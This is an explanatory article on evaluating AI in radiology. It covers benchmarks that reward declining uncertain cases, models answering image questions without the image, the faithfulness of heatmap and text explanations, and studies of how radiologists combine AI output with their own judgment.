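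The maximum score is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. In the invented example below, a full-confidence answer gains or loses 10 points and a low-confidence answer gains or loses 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, full confidence | 110 | 80 |
| Wrong, full confidence | 90 | 20 |
| Right, low confidence | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 0 | 20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 70 |
| **Accuracy** | **55%** | **45%** |
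| **Points** | **200** | **580** |

Model A is right more often than Model B but scores far lower, because it gives 90 wrong answers with full confidence. In a hospital, those could be 90 patients with a wrong diagnosis and no warning to check it. Model B leaves 70 cases to a radiologist.

The radiologists scored 988.7 points, about half the maximum, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Under the rules in the example, a reader who answered all 200 cases with full confidence and got 150 right would score 1,000, so the radiologists' score doesn't mean that they got half of the cases wrong.

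Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of any model, almost equal to the radiologists'. The same model was at least 26 percentage points behind radiologists on the first version of the test, so the smaller gap is probably due mostly to changes in the test, including different cases and a different human panel. The option to say "I don't know" may also have lowered the radiologists' raw accuracy, because those who chose it gave up the chance of guessing correctly.

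The models differed widely in when they declined to answer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at selecting which cases to hand over to a human. Open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The research team says several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

Under this scoring, if a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses at each confidence level, a reader who is 60% sure does best by claiming full confidence. In the example, that earns an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, while a low-confidence answer earns 0.4. The rule therefore rewards a model for declining when it is more likely to be wrong than right, but not for distinguishing a 60% chance of being right from a 95% chance, which a doctor deciding whether to operate would want to know.

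These results date from mid-2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The RadLE team plans to keep adding new ones.

### Answering without the image

A model can score well on questions about medical images without using the images. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, tested six general models on illustrated multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. The images included skin photographs and microscope slides as well as scans. The researchers removed or altered parts of the questions and measured how accuracy changed. These are the results for GPT-5:

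| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image, *JAMA* questions | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image, NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image, 175 NEJM questions that need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Reorder the options, without the image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Reorder the options, with the image | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Replace all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, without the image | 37.7% | 20.0% |
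| Replace all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, with the image | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Swap the image for one that fits a wrong option (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The *JAMA* questions include a description of the patient, and a good doctor could answer some of them from the text. The small drop on these questions is therefore not necessarily a fault in the model, but it means that a high score on them is weak evidence of skill with images.

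The 175 questions are more revealing, because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer them without the image. Guessing among five options would give 20%, and GPT-5 scored nearly twice that without the images. It may have memorised some of the questions, which are online, or learned which diagnoses are common answers. The options can also contain clues, since exam writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score fell to the level of guessing.

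An older model, GPT-4o, scored 3.4% on these questions without the images because it usually refused to answer. That was the worst result of the six under ordinary scoring, but RadLE 2.0's rules would not have penalized it for refusing.

In the last test, the researchers kept the question and options but replaced the image, so that one of the wrong options became right. GPT-5's score fell to 51.7%, which Gu and colleagues interpret as evidence that models rely on learned associations between pictures and answers. But GPT-5 evidently used the new image in about half of the cases, because a model that ignored it would have kept giving the old answer and scored close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that some of the replacement images may also have been harder to interpret.

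Gu and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to what a current model can do, because all six models they tested date from 2025 or earlier and the RadLE results show how much a new model can improve in a few months. The newer models in their study did better even on the altered questions, though the gains were modest. But a better model doesn't fix the flaw in the questions, and a newer one may be even better at guessing from the text.

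*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that three board-certified radiologists, with 6 to 10 years of experience, were more accurate than every AI system tested on a balanced set of questions. Balancing makes it harder to score well by always choosing the most common answer. The paper also sorted the systems by whether their answers depended on the image, did not depend on it or were unstable.

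### A prostate model against routine readings

Specialised models do much better against radiologists than these general models. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a *Radiology* study of PI-CAI-2B, a model trained on 18,471 prostate MRI scans to look for cancer serious enough to need attention. The researchers tested it on three separate groups of men and compared its results with radiologists' readings from standard care.

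| Group | Men | AI's AUC | AI compared with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, suspected cancer | 476 | 0.86 | Agreed with the final diagnosis in 83% of cases, against 67.4% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM, screening | 390 | 0.84 | Agreed in 87.7%, against 72.8%; over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies and similar detection |
| STHLM3-MRI, screening | 1,108 | 0.89 | About 26% more high-grade cancers found, but more than twice as many unnecessary biopsies |

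The researchers, led by Anindo Saha, conclude only that the AI's performance was comparable to standard readings, although the agreement figures seem to clearly favor the AI. Agreement counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Radiologists who send more men for a biopsy to avoid missing a cancer will therefore agree with the final diagnosis less often, especially in screening, where most men have no serious cancer.

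The biopsy results come from one cut-off, which favours specificity. In the STHLM3-MRI group, the model had its highest AUC but also caused the largest increase in unnecessary biopsies. If the radiologists had found 50 high-grade cancers there with 40 unnecessary biopsies, the AI would have found about 63 with more than 80 unnecessary biopsies. Some doctors would accept that exchange and others wouldn't, so the results don't show that either is better overall.

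A hospital using the same cut-off could get either result, depending on its patients. Saha and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals test the model locally and keep monitoring it. They see a possible role for it where specialist radiologists are scarce. In June 2026, researchers launched an international trial to test whether AI can match expert radiologists on prostate MRI (MedImaging International, *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation*, 2026).

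### RADAR against 26 radiologists

Most specialised models look for one disease, but DAMO RADAR looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs and structures on contrast-enhanced CT. The Chinese company Alibaba developed it with a university hospital in Zhejiang and described it in *Science* in September 2026. According to the developers' summary, *RADAR*, the model learned from more than 400,000 examinations and their reports, without anyone labelling the images by hand. It examines the scan organ by organ and matches each organ with the relevant part of the report.

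According to 澎湃新闻's Chinese news report *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), 26 radiologists from 14 institutions and an AI model assessed the CT scans of 300 patients. On average, the model did better than 23 of the radiologists and slightly worse than the other three, who were all senior.

The model beat all 15 junior radiologists on the panel and 8 of the 11 senior ones. With only the seniors on the panel, it would have beaten 73% of the radiologists instead of 88%. That is still a strong result, and very different from GPT-5's on RadLE. But the two tests have little in common, because RADAR chooses among conditions it was built to find, while GPT-5 had to name a diagnosis on RadLE without a fixed list.

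The radiologists worked without the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests, which they would consider in practice. According to 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), the head of radiology at the Zhejiang hospital estimates that a senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes for an abdominal CT. At that speed, 300 scans would take 100 to 150 hours, so a reader in such a study has a strong reason to work faster than usual.

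RADAR's developers also tested it on patients beyond these 300. Its average AUC was 0.913 on nearly 40,000 examinations from real practice and about 0.895 at eight outside centres, which each covered between 68 and 136 of the conditions. In two further groups of patients, with pathology results as the reference standard, its AUC for cancers of the liver, pancreas, stomach and bowel ranged from 0.891 to 0.984. These tests show that the model is accurate at more than one hospital, but they did not include a comparison with radiologists.

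With the model's help, the 26 radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%. The higher sensitivity is a clear improvement only if specificity did not fall.

### What a win justifies

An average over many conditions can hide serious weaknesses. Suppose a model is 2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists on 140 minor conditions and 40 points less accurate on 6 emergencies. Its overall average is still about 0.3 points higher, but no hospital should let it read emergency scans alone. RADAR's developers checked for this kind of problem and found an average AUC of 0.904 for 17 acute conditions on 27,267 emergency scans. A hospital would also want the figure for each condition.

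If a model outperforms radiologists in a well-designed study, that result justifies the claim that it is at least as accurate as those readers on similar cases with the same information. The result is also a good reason to fund a trial in a clinic. It can't show that the model could replace a radiologist, who may notice a disease the model doesn't check for, ask for an earlier scan or call the referring doctor. In the prostate study, even a model with accuracy comparable to radiologists' would have changed how many men had a biopsy.

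Scoring lower than radiologists doesn't make a model useless either. In the invented example at the start of this section, the model solved 10 fewer cases than the radiologists, but it solved 10 that they got wrong. Those 10 patients would benefit if a radiologist could tell when the model was right.

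## What does it show when a model's explanation looks right to a radiologist?

Many products give an explanation with each answer, partly to help a radiologist judge when to believe the answer. If the explanation makes medical sense, she may trust the answer more. That added trust is reasonable only if the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its answer, and she usually can't tell this from the explanation itself.

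### Heatmaps, concept scores and written rationales

Grad-CAM, a common method of making heatmaps, starts from the model's answer, such as "pneumothorax", and works backwards through the model to estimate which image regions raised that answer's score. For vision-language models, developers often show attention instead, meaning how much weight the model gave to each patch of the image. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose attention maps change with the question, highlighting different regions of the same chest X-ray for pneumothorax and for rib fractures. The developers warn that these maps do not outline the disease.

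A concept score describes a model's behaviour over many patients. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) explain the best-known method, TCAV, in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. Researchers collect images of lung nodules with spiky edges and with smooth edges, and find the direction in the model's internal numbers that separates the two groups. They then test whether a small step in the "spiky" direction would raise the model's cancer score. If it would in 80 of 100 cases, the concept score is 0.8. A radiologist can compare this with her knowledge that spiky edges suggest cancer.

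A written rationale gives reasons in words, for example "a thin line at the top of the right lung with no lung markings beyond it".

### How radiologists score an explanation

For heatmaps, a radiologist usually outlines the abnormality first. Researchers keep only the hottest part of the map and calculate intersection over union (IoU), the area inside both shapes divided by the area inside at least one. If the outline covers 200 pixels, the hottest part covers 500, and the two share 150, the IoU is 150/550, or 0.27.

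The hit rate is less strict, because a heatmap scores a hit if its hottest point falls inside the outline. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which a heatmap for a pleural effusion had an IoU of only 0.08 but still counted as a hit.

A heatmap can also score badly because the box drawn around the finding is wrong. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, two radiologists reviewed 120 boxes from a public collection. One judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did. Every box around an enlarged heart passed, but almost none around pulmonary oedema did, since oedema tends to spread through both lungs.

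Experts can't check a written rationale against an outline, so they rate it on a scale or check each statement. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which physicians found a flawed rationale behind 35.5% of one model's correct answers. But a coherent rationale can also receive high marks when the model has misread the image, as happened when a single radiologist graded the breast ultrasound explanations.

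### Plausibility and faithfulness

All of these scores measure plausibility, which is how far an explanation looks right to an expert. None of them measures faithfulness, or how far the explanation reflects what the model used. Suppose several models correctly report a pneumothorax:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The heatmap highlights the thin line at the top of the lung, and the model used that line | The heatmap highlights the top of the lung, but the model used a marker that identifies the hospital |
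| **Implausible** | The heatmap highlights a chest drain, and the model used the drain | The heatmap highlights the edges of the ribs, but the model used the thin line |

A model might rely on a hospital marker if most of its training films with a pneumothorax came from one hospital. It would do well on test films from the same hospitals and fail elsewhere. A radiologist who saw a plausible heatmap would have no reason to suspect this.

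Durak and colleagues report that some pneumothorax models have relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model recognises patients whose pneumothorax has already been found, and could miss an untreated patient in the emergency department. A faithful heatmap would highlight the drain, which would look wrong to a radiologist and expose the fault.

A heatmap can look convincing without reflecting how the model works, partly because some methods respond mainly to the image. In a test described by Durak and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's learned parameters with random numbers. Several methods still produced similar heatmaps, apparently because they were tracing edges and textures.

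### The FDA researchers' framework

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, June 2025), a paper by four FDA researchers, proposes evaluating explanations on four criteria. One is faithfulness, which the paper calls "fidelity".

| Criterion | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the explanation stay similar when the image changes slightly? | Add noise, rotate the image or lower the radiation dose, and compare the heatmaps |
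| Plausibility | Does it agree with experts? | Compare it with experts' outlines, or with where their eyes rested |
| Fidelity | Does it reflect what the model used? | Randomise the model's parameters, remove the highlighted region, or test the method on a simple model whose workings are known |
| Usefulness | Does it help clinicians? | Compare their accuracy or speed with and without it |

They tested the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. Changes in dose and rotation altered the heatmaps even when the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the model to see what each contributes, was more plausible and more faithful than Eigen-CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the model's internal activity. The researchers did not test usefulness, which requires clinicians, and they set no pass marks because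 those would depend on the application.

Lago and colleagues recommend testing in the order of the table, so that experts spend time only on explanations that have passed the first three tests. This order makes sense for choosing what to show users, but it is less suitable for finding faults, because a developer who discards implausible explanations before testing fidelity could discard the heatmap of the chest drain. They give a similar example, in which a flawed model relies on patient information in the background of the image, and advise assessing plausibility and fidelity independently.

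### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

A 2021 benchmark by Saporta and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays, using models of that time. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten kinds of finding, and three others outlined them again to show how well a human would score. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference outlines was 27% lower than the second group's on average, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small or complicated shapes. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower than the second group's.

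The model detected devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well (AUC 0.97), but the hottest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either the model was using something else or the heatmap did not accurately show what it used. Saporta and colleagues could not determine which, and comparing heatmaps with outlines cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria examined whether plausible heatmaps accompany correct answers. They trained two models on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. On 520 findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 58% for one model and 38% for the other, compared with 89% for radiologists.

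They then measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest. If the chest fills half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, the score is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The table compares how well this score and the better model's confidence separated that model's correct alerts from its false ones. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test hospital | Heatmap concentrated on the chest | Model's confidence |
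|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps were informative only in Hanoi, and even there they were less informative than confidence. They had passed the randomisation test, so they did depend on what the model had learned. However, the score gives full credit for heat anywhere in the chest, so it is cruder than the judgment of a radiologist, who would object to heat in the wrong lung.

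### Covering part of the image

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a region of an image by hiding that region and asking the question again. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided chest X-rays into 256 squares, covered one square at a time with grey and recorded how far the model's answer shifted. They then compared these shifts with the model's attention map. For three versions of MedGemma, the correlation was slightly negative on one collection (−0.05 to −0.17) and about 0.06 on another, so attention was a poor guide to which squares affected the answer most.

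Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but 99% of its answers stayed the same when the image was removed. Its attention map could hardly explain answers that didn't depend on the X-ray.

Covering a region of the image is an imperfect test because a grey or black patch is itself unusual and evidence may remain around it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* addresses both problems. The researchers blacked out the box a radiologist had drawn around a finding and, separately, an area of equal size elsewhere. For three multimodal models that used the image, covering the box changed 18% to 34% of correct answers, while covering the matched area changed 10% to 15%.

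Two radiologists read some of the same altered X-rays, and covering the box changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers but only 13% of the other's. A model that keeps its answer when the box is covered may be using legitimate evidence outside the box, as a radiologist would. Swapping the whole X-ray for another patient's gave a clearer result. When the new X-ray had the opposite correct answer, the models that used the image still kept about half of their originally correct answers.

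### Erasing the lesion

A swap changes the whole image. Gurram and colleagues instead removed only the lesion and filled the gap with realistic tissue. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a similar approach only on chest X-rays, because editing models specialised for particular regions were not available for CT or MRI. Gurram and colleagues used LaMa, a general inpainting program, which let them include colonoscopy, breast ultrasound, CT and MRI as well as chest X-rays.

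The study used 219 images with a lesion that experts had outlined. The inpainting model LaMa produced two versions of each: an erased version, in which it filled in the lesion, and a control version, in which it filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere, leaving the lesion intact. Nine commercial models answered the same yes-or-no question about each version, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" A model that uses the lesion should change its answer only for the erased version. If it answers "no" for 60% of erased images and 10% of control images, its score is the difference, 0.5. A model that answers "no" whenever it detects editing would score 0.

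The models answered 83% to 89% of questions correctly when the lesion was present. After the lesion was erased, they still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of images. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 41%, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The difference between erased and control images ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. None of the models reported a finding on a blank grey image, so the question alone did not produce these answers.

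LaMa may have left some of the lesion behind, so Gurram and colleagues asked specialists to read a sample of images without knowing which had been edited. The sample included 36 images in which LaMa had erased the lesion and 36 in which a second program had. They decided in advance that a program would pass only if the upper limit of the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of its edited images that still showed the finding was 10% or less. A program therefore fails if specialists report the finding on even one of its 36 images, because the upper limit is then about 14.5%, compared with 1 − 0.025^(1/36), or 9.7%, if they report it on none.

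The erasures failed by a wide margin. In interim results, one radiologist and one gastroenterologist still saw the finding on 16 of LaMa's 36 images and on 17 of the other program's. The rule was probably too strict, because the specialists also reported a finding on 5 of 36 unedited images that were supposed to be free of lesions, so those images would have failed too. But they saw findings on far more of the erased images, so many of the erasures were probably incomplete.

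That leaves 20 LaMa images that the specialists accepted, including five on which they could not tell. The nine models reported the finding on 43% of these 20 (95% interval 32% to 56%) and on 38% of the 15 with a definite "no" from the specialist. Lesions that a specialist could still see therefore can't entirely explain the persistence, although this evidence comes from few images, with one reader per image. Some of the 43% may be the models' usual false alarms, since they also reported findings on an average of about 24% of ordinary lesion-free images.

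Other clues may explain the rest. A brain tumour can push nearby tissue aside and a breast mass can cast a shadow on ultrasound, and these signs may remain after the erasure. Some questions were only about whether there was "an abnormality", and the image may have contained another one. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it on 38% to 53% of all the erased images.

The experiment tested the model's answers rather than its explanations, but its results limit what an explanation can show. If a model reports a polyp whether or not the polyp is in the image, a heatmap highlighting the polyp in the original image can't show that the answer depended on it. The polyp may have contributed, but other features were enough to produce the answer.

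Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased and control images. It reported only 10% of the erased lesions and was still correct on 85% of images that contained a lesion. But on pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model it started from, so good results on edited images don't guarantee better reading of ordinary ones.

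### Explanations when the advice is right or wrong

An explanation could still be worth showing if it helped clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays alongside a finding suggested by an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7.

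Averaged over all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6 percentage points less accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 7 points less accurate than with both. The text was most misleading when it was largely correct but the suggested finding was wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a white patch in the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Participants were then about 10 points more likely to accept the wrong advice than with no explanation.

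When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, the results reversed. Participants were about 7 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because a bad heatmap put them off correct advice more than bad text did. Text seems to have made people more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Heatmaps and text together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice.

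Participants nevertheless preferred text and ranked heatmaps last. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. Asking clinicians which explanation they find most useful is therefore a poor way to choose one. Specialist radiologists might be harder to mislead, but this experiment can't show whether they are. An earlier randomised study of clinicians, cited by Chapagai and colleagues, found that explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

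### What a plausibility check can rule out

A radiologist can check an explanation against the image and reject a rationale that names the wrong side or describes a line that isn't there. She can also reject a heatmap that doesn't show where the abnormality is, regardless of which parts of the image the model used. If heatmaps repeatedly highlight chest drains or text in the corner, developers have good reason to check whether the model relies on a shortcut, though the heatmap method may be at fault instead.

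A plausible explanation can't rule out that the model relied on a shortcut, such as a hospital marker on the film. To test for one, researchers have to change the image and see whether the answer changes, while controlling for the effect of editing the image at all. They could cover the marker on some films, cover an equally large patch of background on others, and add the marker to films from other hospitals. They can test a written rationale the same way. If it cites a spiky edge, they can smooth the edge and ask the model again.

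Some findings are hard to edit out of an image. Gurram and colleagues point out that filling in the area of a pneumothorax may not remove its signs. Unedited films of the same patient may be a better test. If the patient's lung has fully re-expanded but the drain is still in place, a model that relies on the drain will keep reporting a pneumothorax.

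## Do radiologists catch the AI's errors, and does the pair do better?

A radiologist who kept all of a model's correct answers and corrected all of its wrong ones would be more accurate than she or the model would be alone. She can fall short by giving the model's output too much weight, which researchers call automation bias, or too little, which they call automation neglect.

Most studies compare radiologists who have AI with the same radiologists without it. If the AI is more accurate than the radiologists, they can improve with its help and still do worse than the AI alone. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested software that checks children's abdominal X-rays for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next. With the software, three radiologists' AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.79,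 but the software alone had an AUC of 0.86. The radiologists' specificity rose from 77% to 93%, mostly because one first-year trainee raised far fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity stayed just under 50%, although the software alone detected 82% of the cases. The radiologists seem to have accepted the software's negative results much more readily than its positive ones.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

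Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients from Stanford to study how radiologists combine an AI's answer with their own. Their paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, was first issued in July 2023 and revised in August 2026.

Radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities for a list of findings added, with the clinical history added (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both added. For each finding, they used a slider to show how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

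The team used three designs because each has a different weakness:

| Radiologists | Cases each | Order of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 159 from teleradiology companies | 60 | Each case once, with 15 cases in each condition |
| 33 from a Vietnamese hospital group | 60 | Each case four times, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 from teleradiology companies | 50 | Each case twice, first without AI and then with it |

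Nobody in the largest group could remember a case from an earlier reading, but the researchers could not compare one person's answers to the same film with and without AI. The other two groups allow that comparison, but readers may remember a film or benefit from a second look.

The reference standard came from averaging the probabilities that five chest specialists at another hospital assigned after seeing the clinical history. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with those specialists, and the history may have helped participants partly because the specialists had seen it too.

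### More accurate than most readers, but little help to them

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest. The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining each radiologist's answer with the AI's gave an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' answers and the AI's contained some different information.

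When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their answers and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their answers came no closer to the panel's on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the distance from the panel's answer by 4%.

Radiologists did no better on average with the AI because its benefits in some cases and harms in others cancelled out. They improved when the AI gave a probability near zero and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. They also improved on cases where they had been unsure without the AI, and got worse where they had been confident that a finding was absent.

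Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the films at Stanford, and paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. Before starting, they had also seen 50 example films with the AI's output, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought the AI was inaccurate.

### How a second opinion can make an answer worse

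Extra information should never make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, because she can disregard anything that adds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes in how radiologists combine the two opinions. They compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule, under which:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is how common a piece of evidence is when the finding is present divided by how common it is when the finding is absent.

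In this invented example, a radiologist sees a hazy patch on a film, and the AI gives airspace opacity a 30% probability. The table shows how often these things happen in 1,000 films.

| | Opacity present | Opacity absent | Share with opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Radiologist sees a hazy patch | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| AI gives 30% | 24 | 56 | 30% |
| Both | 20 | 40 | 33% |

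The patch makes the radiologist 50% sure there is an opacity before she sees the AI's output. The AI's score of 30% is, on its own, evidence for an opacity, because it is three times the usual rate of opacities. The AI gives this score to 24% of films with an opacity and 6.2% of films without one, a likelihood ratio of 3.9.

But the AI is mostly responding to the same patch, which she has already taken into account. Among films with a visible patch, a score of 30% is less common when the opacity is real (20 of 80) than when it isn't (40 of 80), because real opacities usually get higher scores. So the correct likelihood ratio is 0.5, and her probability should fall from 50% to 33%. If she treats the AI's score as independent evidence, she will use a ratio of 3.9 and raise her probability instead.

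Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect. They estimated it together with automation neglect, using a formula in which each source of information has a weight:

log(new odds) = d × log(old odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

Correct updating has both weights equal to 1. In the version that fitted the data best, radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's a weight of 0.26, and used the likelihood ratio for an independent witness. In the example, the old odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so only the AI's weight matters:

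| How the radiologist combines the opinions | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.5 | 33% |
| Gives the AI too little weight | 0.5^0.26 = 0.84 | 46% |
| Treats the AI as independent | 3.9 | 79% |
| Makes both mistakes | 3.9^0.26 = 1.42 | 59% |

With automation neglect alone, the radiologist moves in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI still helps. When she treats the AI as independent, she moves in the wrong direction. Her distrust of the AI then makes that move smaller, so training her to trust it more without correcting her assumption of independence could make this answer worse.

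The same pattern appeared in the experiment. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, while correct updating would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated on which readings the second mistake should move radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction. On those readings, 22.5% of the total, AI help moved the estimates 0.042 further from the panel's answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 25% of readings where they predicted a benefit, it moved the estimates 0.095 closer. On the rest, where they could not predict the direction, it moved them 0.032 further away. Weighted by each group's share of readings, the three effects almost cancel.

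The estimates rest on the assumption that a radiologist's probabilities for all the findings capture everything she saw that overlaps with the AI's evidence. If she noticed relevant details that her probabilities don't reflect, the estimated overlap would be wrong. The result that uncertain AI predictions made readers worse doesn't rely on this assumption, because it comes directly from comparing readings with and without AI.

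### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, seeing its output improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone did even better. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its output. A radiologist with AI is therefore the best choice for few cases, and Agarwal and colleagues favour giving each case either to the AI or to an unassisted radiologist.

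They calculated the best way to divide airspace opacity cases between radiologists and the AI, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. If missing an opacity costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read 51% of cases, mostly without AI. If radiologists correctly updated their judgments on the AI's output, the best policy at $10,000 per miss would instead send only 21% of cases to the AI alone and most of the others to radiologists using AI.

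The study did not test this policy in a hospital, and the calculation covers only one finding at a time, while a chest X-ray can show many. If the AI decides whether there is an opacity but a radiologist still has to look for a pneumothorax, she has to open the X-ray anyway, and the hospital saves much less of her time.

### What depends on a 2019 model

The AI in the experiment was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave only probabilities, with no boxes or explanations, and could not use the clinical history. A current model might outperform more of the radiologists than the 78% CheXpert did, and might give fewer uncertain predictions, which did the most harm in the experiment. The average effect of AI help could then be positive, and the best division of cases between radiologists and AI would change. A model that can read the history would also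 remove part of the radiologists' advantage.

The mistakes in updating may last longer, since they concern how people treat advice based on evidence they have already seen. They would also do more harm with a better model, because a radiologist who gives its output a weight of 0.26 discounts more good advice. But a model that points to the evidence might change how radiologists weigh its output. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI.

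### Who benefits from the AI

The team has published its data as Collab-CXR, and others have used it to study which radiologists benefit from AI. On the two main findings, 48% of the 227 radiologists improved with AI.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the participants and all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from increasing their error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. Without AI, their average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points, so the effect was large enough to change some radiologists' rankings.

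Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI, and neither did their accuracy without it. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between poor skill and large gains when they used the same films to measure both, but it disappeared when they used separate films. The false link came from regression to the mean. Suppose a radiologist's error is usually 10 points, but she has bad luck on one set of films and scores 13. When she reads them again with AI, she will probably be back near 10, and the AI will seem to have removed 3 points of error.

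*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* returned to the question in November 2026 with all 227 radiologists. Their accuracy over the 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. As in the earlier analysis, a radiologist's accuracy alone did not significantly predict the gain. The paper also measured how closely each radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. If two radiologists are both right 90% of the time, the one who is 91% confident on average is better calibrated than the one who is 98% confident.

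Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with better calibration gained more, by about 0.5 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation. This makes sense, because someone who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to take advice. Among those with similar calibration, the less accurate gained more, by about 0.7 points. The evidence is tentative, because the link with calibration was not significant with a more detailed measure of calibration or in a subset of 140 radiologists.

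Radiologists also differ in how they respond to AI in hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who used software to find blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of its alerts and others almost none, with no clear relation to experience. The share of rejected alerts fell from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second. Radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have started checking them less carefully. The rejection rate can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't measure how many of the accepted alerts were false.

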